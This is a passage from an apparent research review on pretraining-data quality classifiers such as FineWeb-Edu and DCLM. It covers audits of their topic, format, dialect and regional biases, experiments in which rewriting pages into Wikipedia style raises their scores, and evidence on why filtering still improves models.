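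Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with two other standards of quality. One was examiners' grades on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for people who speak another language. The correlation was 0.12, which means that grades account for about 1.4% of the variation in scores. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw personal stories. The filter's scores for essays with high and low grades differed by less than 8 points.

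The other standard was the Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning novels and nonfiction, and lower even than fan fiction. Neither grades nor prizes measure truth. But if a filter's scores barely reflect the quality of the English when the topic changes, they are unlikely to reflect the care that went into a text.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the same question on the wider web in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page where the owners describe themselves, and used programs to extract topics, occupations and countries from the descriptions. They then ran ten filters on one other randomly chosen page from each site.

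Five of the filters are meant to measure quality with a trained model. Four of these are classifiers that differ only in their reference set, and the fifth scores pages by their perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. A sixth is a set of rules DeepMind wrote for its language model Gopher, and the other four identify English. For most of the trained filters, Lucy and colleagues simulated keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages and, separately, removing only the bottom 10%. A filter whose scores were unrelated to occupation would keep 10% of each occupation's pages in the first simulation and remove 10% in the second.

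| Reference set | Kept most often (top 10% stay) | Removed most often (bottom 10% go) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books, as for GPT-3 | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
| OpenWebText | Game developer 43%, game designer 39% | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Wikipedia | Laureate 35%, soprano 33% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |
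| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |

Home inspectors' websites score low on all four filters. Such a site may be an excellent source on damp walls, but few Wikipedia articles or popular Reddit links resemble it. Topics show the same pattern as occupations. The filter that uses GPT-3's mix most often removes pages from sites about homes, real estate and cleaning services, and most often keeps pages from sites about news, film and books.

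The last row of the table is especially relevant to truth because its classifier was trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to cite reliable sources, so these pages are about as close as any common reference set comes to being selected for reliability. The classifier still sorted pages largely by subject, with news, clubs and music at the top and blogs and furniture at the bottom. It learned the subjects those pages cover, but Lucy and colleagues had no reliability ratings to compare with its scores, so whether it also learned anything about reliability is unknown.

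The audit tested how much each characteristic matters when the others are held constant. Topic often had a larger effect than region or whether the site belonged to a person or an organization, particularly for the quality classifiers. Longer pages scored higher on every trained filter except Wikipedia perplexity. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five trained quality filters.

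Individuals' pages survived more often than organizations' pages under each of the ten filters, and nearly always did so within a topic too. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can pay for editing. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and contained more "words" without letters, such as product codes. Passing a filter should therefore not be equated with professional polish.

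The Gopher rules removed 42% of pages by jewelry designers and 16% of those by counselors. Sites about fashion, furniture and online shops lost the most pages under these rules. Much of their content is in pictures, so little is left once a program extracts the text.

Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. CLD2, a program that identifies English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic partly explains this, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belong to a cluster about equipment and product quality. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asia was still at the greatest disadvantage with all four language identifiers. Some of the pages included passages in another language, and the programs also mistook English text with many foreign names for non-English text. These controlled results concern language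 identification, which happens before quality scoring, so they don't show that quality classifiers penalize authors for being Asian.

A filter's selections depend on its method as well as its reference set. Across topics, Wikipedia perplexity had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with the classifier trained on Wikipedia, but 0.86 with fastText's estimate of whether a page is in English. Two developers who both say they select text resembling Wikipedia may therefore be selecting quite different text.

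### Topic and format in newer classifiers

The filters in *AboutMe* predate FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined those two in *Organize the Web*. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorial, news article and comment section, and had Llama 3.1 405B label sample pages. They trained small classifiers on those labels and ran them on a cleaned crawl of 200 billion tokens. They then used each quality classifier to select the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens, about 15% of the total, and compared the mix of topics and formats before and after.

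| | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier | After DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | | | |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| **Formats** | | | |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
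| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier shifts the corpus toward subjects in the school curriculum. It quadruples the share of history and cuts games, sports and entertainment to about a fifth of their former share. DCLM's classifier changes the mix of topics less, but it strongly favors certain formats. For example, it roughly triples the share of question-and-answer forums, which fits its reference set of chatbot answers and forum explanations.

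News articles and comment sections had similar shares before DCLM's filter, but afterward there were three times as many tokens from comment sections as from news articles. Journalists and editors check news articles before publication, at least in principle, while nobody checks most comments. The GPT-3 filter had favored pages from news sites, so changing the reference set seems to have reversed that preference, although *AboutMe* and *Organize the Web* define news differently. DCLM's classifier is a doubtful choice for a developer who filters for quality because edited text is more accurate.

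FineWeb-Edu's shift is more encouraging because knowledge articles and academic writing grew from about 6% of the text to about 25%. Wettig and colleagues define a knowledge article as neutral in style and published on a moderated platform or by a reputable source. It is the only format in their scheme whose definition partly reflects source reliability. These formats seem likely to be more accurate than the product pages and comments they replace, and if so, the new mix alone raises accuracy. The labels can't confirm this because the labeling model was given only each page's text and address, and didn't check any claims.

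Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's classifier more than doubled the share of health text. Health text includes both sound medical advice and quackery, so the larger share does not show that the selected pages are more accurate.

Wettig and colleagues also measured how much of each filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They trained models on text that matched each filter's mix but was otherwise chosen at random. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore helps largely by changing the mix, while most of DCLM's gain depends on which documents its classifier selects within each combination of topic and format. Wettig and colleagues suggest that scores for individual documents may reflect properties their categories miss, such as misspellings and factual errors. They measured neither, so the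 unexplained part of DCLM's gain isn't evidence that its classifier detects errors.

Register, the kind of language that suits a situation, overlaps with format. *Register Always Matters* (2025) reports that when models are trained on web text from one register at a time, the choice of register substantially changes their benchmark scores. Opinion writing was among the registers that helped. The study did not audit a filter, but it implies that a developer who picks a filter by benchmark scores may also be favoring certain registers. An audit should be feasible because the multilingual web corpus HPLT 3.0 has both register and quality labels, according to *propella-1* (2026).

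Whole corpora also differ in ways that are hard to see. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, trained a small model to identify which corpus a passage came from. It was right 89.8% of the time on passages from RefinedWeb, DCLM's corpus and FineWeb-Edu, compared with 33% for random guessing. Quality classifiers don't account for all of this. For instance, DCLM's text extraction tool inserts many line breaks, which make DCLM's passages easy to recognize.

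When Mansour and Heckel sorted passages by theme, they found much less advertising in the four corpora filtered with a trained model than in the three without one. Less advertising could well mean fewer false claims, but they measured only theme. Filtering also affects how a model writes, because differences between corpora carry over to the text that models generate. Mansour and Heckel gave their program text from three language models, each trained on a different corpus, and it matched 89.2% of the passages to the right corpus.

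### African American Language

Dialect is a useful test because it can vary while the facts stay the same. Many African Americans speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a program trained on tweets to look for African American Language in twelve corpora. It labeled about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb chosen by a classifier, so such documents appear to be about thirty times less common after filtering.

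They also ran 16 filters on web pages that the program had labeled with high confidence as either African American Language or White Mainstream English, the variety common in American schools and news. These included the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters, along with AskLLM and QuRating, which use a language model's ratings. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower scores to the pages in African American Language.

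The labels are a serious weakness. Three speakers of African American Language read a sample of the pages that the program had picked out of another corpus, C4. They found features of the variety in 45% of the pages labeled with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those labeled with the highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers, which a filter would have good reason to drop. The test of the 16 filters used only pages labeled with high confidence, so it may have compared junk with prose as much as one dialect with another. The mainstream pages were also about 50% longer on average, and length alone raises many filters' scores.

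In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues avoided the labeling problem for speech by using transcripts of recorded conversations with speakers of African American Language. They compared these with hip hop lyrics and tweets, and 11 of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. The experiment included no matching conversations in mainstream English, so it shows a preference among genres but can't show whether the filters prefer one dialect to the other. A better test would score the same passages in both dialects.

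To the extent that the thirtyfold drop reflects dialect, the filter is discarding both accurate and inaccurate statements because of how people phrased them.

### Languages other than English

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a classifier trained in some languages can score text in another. The classifiers take multilingual embeddings as input and learn from reference sets of exam questions, instructions and chatbot answers. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French web pages much as one trained on French did, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

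That would be hard to explain if the classifier relied on particular words. It might have learned something general about informative writing, or it might have learned the layout of exam questions and chatbot answers, which look similar in every language. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell which. They assume that good text has "high logical and factual coherence", but their experiments test whether classifiers agree and how well models perform, not whether the pages are accurate.

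They also found that a classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan agreed less well with the French one, at 0.71. They suggest that closely related grammar may interfere. However, this classifier had a different, larger reference set than the Nordic one, which could explain the lower agreement instead.

### Which classifiers have faced a test of reliability

The audits cover very different properties for different filters.

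| Filter | Properties compared with its scores | Reliability or accuracy ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's, as rebuilt | Topic, length, pronouns, neighborhood, occupation, region | Outlet reliability: no significant difference |
| Wikipedia classifiers and perplexity | Topic, occupation, region, dialect | Not compared |
| DCLM's | Topic, format, dialect | Not compared |
| FineWeb-Edu's | Topic, format, dialect | Not compared |
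| AskLLM and QuRating | Dialect | Not compared |
| Turki and colleagues' multilingual classifiers | Agreement across languages | Not compared |

The only comparison with reliability ratings in these studies is therefore for a filter from 2020, and none of the studies checked the claims on individual pages. The studies don't cover the classifiers used for Dolma 3 and Gaperon, or the two that NVIDIA trained for Nemotron-CC, which also uses DCLM's classifier. Gaperon's developers asked their teacher model to consider accuracy, but they tested the small classifier against the teacher's labels, not against facts. Scoring deliberately false text is another way to test a filter, though it can't show how often the filter keeps accurate and inaccurate pages from an ordinary crawl.

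Repeating the news comparison with newer filters would take little work. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers are public, and so is the list of rated outlets that Gururangan and colleagues used. With a few thousand articles from each group, matched by topic, researchers could at least learn whether the null result from GPT-3's filter also holds for these classifiers.

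## Experiments that change the style and keep the content

An audit compares different pages, so its findings usually have several possible explanations. A science page that passes a filter differs from a sports page that fails it in author, length and vocabulary as well as subject, and a regression can control only for measured features. In a rewriting experiment, the researcher changes the style of a page, tries to keep every claim, and scores both versions. If the claims stay the same, any difference in score comes from the style.

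That "if" matters, because with thousands of pages a language model has to do the rewriting, and nobody reads all of its output.

### 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open language model, rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep all the facts, even inessential ones, add nothing new, and stay within about 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three rubric classifiers: FineWeb-Edu's and the two NVIDIA trained for Nemotron-CC, which are public under the name NemoCurator.

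| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages scoring 2 or less that reach 3 when rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper gives FineWeb-Edu's share as about 7% in the abstract but 6% in the body, where 7% is the figure for NemoCurator Mixtral. Its only table of results lists mean scores, which don't show which figure is correct, so "6 or 7%" is the safest reading.

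That small share of the web is large relative to what the filter keeps. FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If the share of documents is similar, rewriting every page would increase the number that pass by more than half, before subtracting any pages that drop below the threshold, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't count. At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still lets through about 1% of the rewritten pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz consider it the worst of the three classifiers there, even though its average score changed least.

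The effect varied widely across their examples. A review of a cup of tea, in which the writer describes picking chocolate chips out of the tea filter, scored 0.52. The rewritten version, headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", scored 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu rounds up to a passing 3. A post inviting readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which would still fail. The score for a description of a classroom exercise on binary code barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

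The tea review is a mistake even by FineWeb-Edu's own standard, since the rubric reserves the third point for material relevant to school curricula.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas, took 20,000 from each, and repeated the experiment with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in all 26 areas, so the style effect isn't confined to one subject. In books and literature, nearly three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median original. Science pages were among the highest scoring, as the audits would suggest.

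The three classifiers provide less independent evidence than it seems, because they all use the same embedding model and learned from scores for the same sample of pages. A quirk of that embedding model could affect all three.

### Whether the rewritten pages deserve their scores

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conclude that these filters are biased toward style. But a rewrite can remove clutter and repair confusing sentences, and FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives credit for clear writing. Some of the pages that crossed the threshold may have become better training text.

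Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on FineWeb pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored 4 or 5 averaged 11.82. When Wikipedia-style rewrites of such pages made up half of the training text, the average rose to 13.14. Rewriting therefore helped even with pages already near the top of the classifier's scale.

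Rewriting helped the lowest-scoring pages much less. Pages scoring 0 or 1 gave an average of 8.83, and replacing half of that text with tutorial-style rewrites raised the average to 9.63, closing about a quarter of the gap to the high-scoring pages. Scores for repeated runs varied by 0.16 to 0.49, so the gain is probably real, though small.

Pages just below a threshold may benefit more from rewriting. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, reports a test on pages that scored between 1.5 and 2 on a German counterpart of FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Models trained on rewritten versions of these pages performed about as well as models trained on pages selected at thresholds of 2 and 3.

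*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a filter correctly accepts rewrites. Yu and Xiong started with web text that had passed only rule-based filters, then used DCLM's fastText classifier to select the best originals and, separately, the best rewrites. Of the high-scoring rewrites in the style of Wikipedia, 42.5% came from originals that scored below the threshold. This result also shows the style effect in a word-based classifier that shares no embedding model with the other three.

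Yu and Xiong then trained models on equal amounts of selected originals and selected rewrites. The models' scores are averages over 22 tasks, on DCLM's scale, where 0 corresponds to random guessing.

| Training text | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring originals only | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| High-scoring originals plus lower-scoring originals | 27.1 | not tested |
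| High-scoring originals plus Wikipedia-style rewrites | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| High-scoring originals plus rewrites by Yu and Xiong's own model | 29.7 | 36.7 |

Training on the Wikipedia-style rewrites worked better than training on lower-scoring originals, but worse than repeating the high-scoring originals more often. So rewriting seems to improve a page, though by less than the classifier's score implies.

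The last row is a counterexample. Yu and Xiong trained a small rewriting model with rewards for raising a quality rating and for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. Of its high-scoring rewrites, 63.5% came from originals below the threshold, and adding its rewrites to the training data improved language models at every size tested. In a separate test with a 400-million-parameter model, using only rewrites of low-scoring originals produced 77% of the gain. A filter that rejects these originals rejects useful content because of how it is presented.

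The 6 or 7% of pages that crossed the threshold in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment therefore probably include some that became more useful and some, like the tea review, that only became more formal. Nobody has trained a model on just those pages, so the proportions are unknown.

### When the rewriter changes the facts

A rewriter can also add or lose facts, so that the two versions of a page differ in more than style. The rewritten page about binary code ends with a sentence recommending it to educators, which the original doesn't have. The page's score didn't rise, so the added praise can't have helped much, but it shows that the rewriter didn't always follow its instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies and describe their numbers as approximate.

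Yu and Xiong measured such losses for other rewriters. They broke 30,000 originals into key points and checked whether each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. Their model preserved 95% of the points. They also tested two methods that only prompt a language model, including the Wikipedia-style method. The worse of the two omitted about 12 times as many points as their model did.

They also trained a version of their rewriting model without the rewards for faithfulness. Its quality rating, which a language model assigns using 13 criteria, quickly rose to a high level, but its rewrites became less similar in meaning to the originals. Models trained on these rewrites did worse than those trained on the faithful ones. A rewriter optimized only for a quality rating can therefore score well even when it changes the meaning of the source text.

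*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) reports that rewriting the instructions and answers used to train chatbots moved many examples from scores of 0–2 toward 2–4. It cautions that the higher scores don't establish factual correctness.

Invented facts still probably don't explain most of the increase in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment. The rewriter would have had to add educational material in all 26 subject areas, despite being told not to and having a length limit. However, someone would have to read both versions of a page to know whether the rewriter had invented facts in it.

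### Whether the bias starts with the teacher model

A bias toward style, like a missed error, could come from the teacher model or from the small model's imperfect copying of it. To investigate the teacher, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students score 100 pages with FineWeb-Edu's rubric, with three students scoring each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of FineWeb-Edu's teacher.

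This suggests that the teacher scores pages too high, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the pages. They picked pages whose classifier scores changed most with rewriting, then sampled evenly across the language model's scores. Such a sample contains far more high scores than the web does. Some of those scores will be high by accident, and another grader would tend to score those pages lower even if the first grader had no bias.

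A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Pages sampled evenly from 0 to 5 have an average score of 2.5, while FineWeb pages average about 1.2. If 30% of the variation in the model's scores were noise, an unbiased second grader would be expected to average about 2.1. That alone would produce a gap of 0.4 points, half of what the students' scores showed. (The 30% is invented, and the average for pages that change a lot with rewriting may not be 1.2.)

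The check also doesn't isolate style. To do that, Llama would have to score the original and rewritten versions of the same pages. If its scores rose as much as the small classifier's, the classifier would have learned the bias from Llama. If they stayed level, the bias would have arisen when the classifier was trained to imitate Llama's scores.

Other studies test language models as judges of answers to questions, where researchers can vary one feature at a time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple way to add headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five models tested preferred it 73–97% of the time on the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, was much closer to neutral in the main experiment. Formatting had a larger effect than length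 in every model.

Some studies also find a preference for longer answers, even when they are less clear or accurate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this preference among known biases. It also cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting influence human judges as well as models, so replacing the teacher model with people would not necessarily solve the problem.

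*The Silent Judge* (2025) tests how signs of authority affect a model's preferences by attaching labels to answers and then swapping them. The two models it tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favored answers labeled as written by a human over those labeled as written by a language model, and favored both over answers labeled as coming from an unknown source. GPT-4o also favored "expert" over "human" on questions from Explain Like I'm Five, the forum that supplies part of DCLM's reference set. Both models favored answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950. Favoring newer answers is sometimes sensible, but not here, because the dates were assigned arbitrarily.

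Researchers have studied formality less than formatting or length. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes the closest evidence, earlier work in which models chose eloquent answers over more accurate ones and their explanations cited the quality of the writing.

These percentages don't transfer directly to pretraining filters. A judge choosing between two answers with the same content can only compare their presentation, so even a tiny preference for one style can decide nearly every pair. FineWeb-Edu's teacher scored one page at a time against a rubric, and the same preference might change its score by a tenth of a point or by a whole point. The studies suggest that the teacher probably has a style bias, but they don't show how large it is.

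*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which uses a language model to label individual lines of web text, argues that models are probably well suited to recognizing high-quality text because they are good at producing fluent, readable text. This is a fair argument about readability, but it gives no reason to expect models to notice a wrong date in a readable sentence.

### How machine-written text scores

Qwen wrote all of the Wikipedia-style pages, so the classifiers may have been responding to language-model prose rather than encyclopedic prose. *It's All Training* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It introduces SYNTH, a corpus that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and reports FineWeb-Edu classifier scores for 100 English documents from each of several corpora. SYNTH averaged 2.23, well above real Wikipedia at 1.64 and ordinary FineWeb pages at 1.21.

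Real Wikipedia's score of 1.64 is also not far above the 1.49 that FineWeb pages averaged after Qwen rewrote them, although the two studies scored different portions of each page. If encyclopedic style alone produced high scores, Wikipedia should lead by more.

Subject matter and format could explain some of the difference. SYNTH draws mostly on articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, while a random Wikipedia article may be about a minor footballer. SYNTH's documents also consist of a question, written-out reasoning and an answer, which is an educational format. Researchers could separate the effects of encyclopedic style and machine prose by having the same model rewrite pages informally and having people rewrite some of those pages in the style of Wikipedia.

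Machine authorship doesn't raise scores in every genre. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, compared YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 with comments that language models wrote for the same videos. They joined the comments into longer documents and ran them through filters modeled on GneissWeb's and NVIDIA's. Human and machine-written comments had similar, mostly low scores for educational value. The filters kept the most text from the human comments and from the most varied machine-written set, in which several models were each told to discuss a different aspect of the video. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), by contrast, found that learned quality classifiers score some generated content above genuine content.

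Some filters favor machine-written prose by design. *GneissWeb* describes training its second fastText classifier on 200,000 examples of good text, of which 190,000 are textbooks, blog posts, stories and similar documents written by the language model Mixtral 8x7B. The examples of bad text are web pages that a larger Mixtral model rated poorly. The classifier should therefore give high scores to writing like Mixtral's, whether or not it is correct.

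### The missing experiment with false facts

All of these experiments try to keep the facts and change the style. Nobody appears to have published the reverse test of a pretraining filter, which would keep the style and falsify the facts. The closest evidence again comes from models that judge answers. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists insensitivity to factual errors among these models' known biases. Adeola's near-copies with one changed fact would suit a filter test, but that study measured embedding similarity, not quality scores.

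Researchers could run the experiment on a few thousand passages whose claims they have checked. They would pair passages that use opposite or interchangeable details, such as "higher" in one about pressure cookers and "lower" in one about mountains. Swapping the details makes both passages false but leaves their combined vocabulary unchanged. Any average change in score would then have to come from how the words fit their context, not from the classifier scoring certain words higher.

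The experiments would also need edits of the same size that leave the passages true, such as replacing a word with a synonym, because any edit can move a score slightly. The important comparison is how false and harmless edits each change the average score and the share of passages that pass the filter's actual threshold. Varying the number of errors would show whether ten wrong facts lower a passage's score when one does not.

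Scoring the passages with the teacher model as well would show whether it gives false passages lower scores. If it does but the small classifier doesn't, a better small model might help. If neither does, developers would have to change the teacher or its instructions.

Researchers could also rewrite the same passages in the style of Wikipedia and have people check that the claims are unchanged. They could then compare the effect of style on the score with the effect of truth. Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score by 0.30 points, so errors would have to lower a false passage's score by more than that to outweigh the average gain from rewriting.

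## Why these filters still improve models

A tea review can pass FineWeb-Edu's threshold if it is rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. Developers still use such filters, arguing that models trained on filtered text score better. The evidence for this is strong, but it doesn't establish why the scores improve. Filtered text might contain fewer errors, but it might also just contain less junk, more school science, or more passages that look like exam questions.

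### How much filtering helps

Li and colleagues compared seven ways of selecting documents. They started from web text that had passed rule-based filters and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection. They scored the models on DCLM's 22-task scale.

| Filter | What it selects | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None after the rules | Everything | 27.5 |
| PageRank, top 20% | Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
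| SemDedup | Documents that don't repeat the content of others | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | Text whose embedding resembles good examples | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Text that a language model calls helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Text that a small model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Text whose words are among a small model's likeliest guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText, with OpenHermes and ELI5 | Text whose wording resembles good examples | 30.2 |

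Filtering with fastText, a very simple classifier, gained 2.7 points over no filter. Filtering by PageRank, the closest thing in the table to a measure of a page's reputation, lost 1.4 points. Pages attract links for many reasons besides accuracy, so the PageRank result is only weak evidence about source reliability.

Strict selection worked best. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when trained on the top 10% of documents, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of the final corpus beat Meta's Llama 2 of the same size by 5 points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and took about a seventh of the computation to train. Other differences between the two models may explain part of that lead, but a developer would need a very good reason to give up such a large reduction in computation.

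Training on accurate sources doesn't always raise the 22-task average. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site, the score rose for three weaker web corpora but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for their own. In another test, adding only the Wikipedia text that their classifier rated highest lowered the score from 31.7 to 31.0. They did little to test how much scores vary between runs, so the smaller drop could be chance. Still, these results would be surprising if the filter helped mainly by making the training text more accurate.

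### Whether people would choose the same text

Li and colleagues also checked the filters against human judgment. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors labeled 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model, with three people reading each document. Their average agreement was 71%.

The researchers then used the AUC to measure how well each filter separated the documents that the majority called good from the rest. The AUC is the probability that a filter scores a random good document above a random bad one, so guessing gives 50%. AskLLM reached about 82%, and the best and worst fastText filters both reached about 73%. Yet the model trained on AskLLM's selection scored about 28.5 on the 22 tasks, while several fastText filters produced models that scored above 31. A filter's agreement with people hardly predicted how good a model it would produce. Li and colleagues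 suspect that people would choose too narrow a range of text.

The instructions told the annotators to think about the tests the model would take, everyday requests such as writing a letter, and harmful content. They didn't mention checking facts, so the annotators' judgments didn't test whether people prefer accurate text.

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, describes a small set of web documents that its developers picked by hand. Each document was clearly good or clearly bad but likely to fool a classifier, such as a well-written page on a taboo subject. On this set, DCLM's classifier had an AUC of 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's had 0.52, barely better than chance. Reflection's own classifier, which learned from a language model tuned to match human labels, reached 0.91.

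Filtering with Reflection's classifier also produced better models. On average, a developer using DCLM's classifier would have needed about 35% more computation to match their performance. Performance was measured by loss on held-out web text, and the better a model predicts the text, the lower its loss. The measure involved no exam questions, so this gain can't come from practice at answering them. But Reflection chose the held-out text, which may share some of the features its classifier selects for. Loss also doesn't measure truth. On a page of false physics, a model lowers its loss by predicting the false claim.

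### Better answers without closer imitation

Nait Saada and colleagues presented evidence at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 against a common explanation for why classifiers that use a reference set succeed. According to that explanation, the classifiers find web text similar to the reference set, and training on this text is the best substitute for training on the reference set itself.

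The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on selections from RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus. To make the selections, they used a logistic regression classifier on embeddings, trained with each of five reference sets in turn: OpenOrca, the OpenHermes and ELI5 mixture from DCLM, a collection of informative web text called KnowledgePile, a set of mathematical web pages called OpenWebMath, and ARC-Easy. ARC-Easy is a benchmark of grade-school science questions, so the filter trained with it selected text resembling the test. The researchers kept smaller and smaller shares of the corpus, but always enough that no model had to train on the same page twice.

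Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the selection tightened, except with OpenWebMath, where it dipped at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected text had become too specialized. Using ARC-Easy as its own reference set worked best.

Nait Saada and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the reference set. If filtering worked by imitation, these predictions should have improved along with accuracy. With four of the five reference sets, they improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. For OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Both measures kept improving only with ARC-Easy.

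This happens because the classifier ranks pages by the ratio of their probabilities in the reference set and on the web, so text that is common in both gets a low rank. An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Kind of text | Reference set | Whole web | Ratio | Top 10% of the web | Top 2% of the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved exercises | 40% | 2% | 20 | 20% | 100% |
| Explanatory articles | 40% | 8% | 5 | 80% | 0% |
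| Chat and opinion | 20% | 90% | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| **Overlap with the reference set** | 100% | 30% | | 60% | 40% |

Keeping the top 10% raises the overlap with the reference set from 30% to 60%. Tightening the filter to 2% leaves only solved exercises, and the overlap falls to 40%. A model that uses this selection is trained on none of the kinds of text that make up most of the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues describe the filtered text as a reweighted version of the reference set. The weight of each kind of text is its share of the filtered text divided by its share of the reference set. This weight depends on *r*, which is the text's share of the reference set divided by its share of the web. If *r* is below the filter's cut-off, the weight is 0. Otherwise, it is 1/(*kr*), where *k* is the share of the web that the filter keeps. With *k* at 10%, chat and opinion get a weight of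 0, explanatory articles get 2, and solved exercises get 0.5.

The filter therefore discards the part of the reference set that looks like ordinary web text. In the example, the articles just above the cut-off gain the most weight. The most distinctive part of the set gains less because such text is rare on the web, and the filter can keep only what is there.

Discarding the ordinary part seems to help. The researchers sorted KnowledgePile's documents into ten groups by score. As the training filter got stricter, models kept getting better at predicting the top group and got sharply worse at predicting the bottom one. The researchers also continued training a larger model on the same number of tokens from either the top tenth of KnowledgePile or all of it. Only the top tenth improved ARC-Easy accuracy.

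Nait Saada and colleagues also tested a method that samples web text to match the reference set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on the matched text predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on filtered text, but answered fewer ARC-Easy questions correctly. Models trained on matched text answered more questions correctly only when the reference set was ARC-Easy itself.

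They also found that filtered text can beat the reference set as training material. They took the top 20% of the web according to the OpenOrca classifier as a new, very large reference set, then selected the 1% of web text that scored highest against it. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set. Because the new reference set was itself filtered web text, the experiment mostly compares a strict filter with a loose one.

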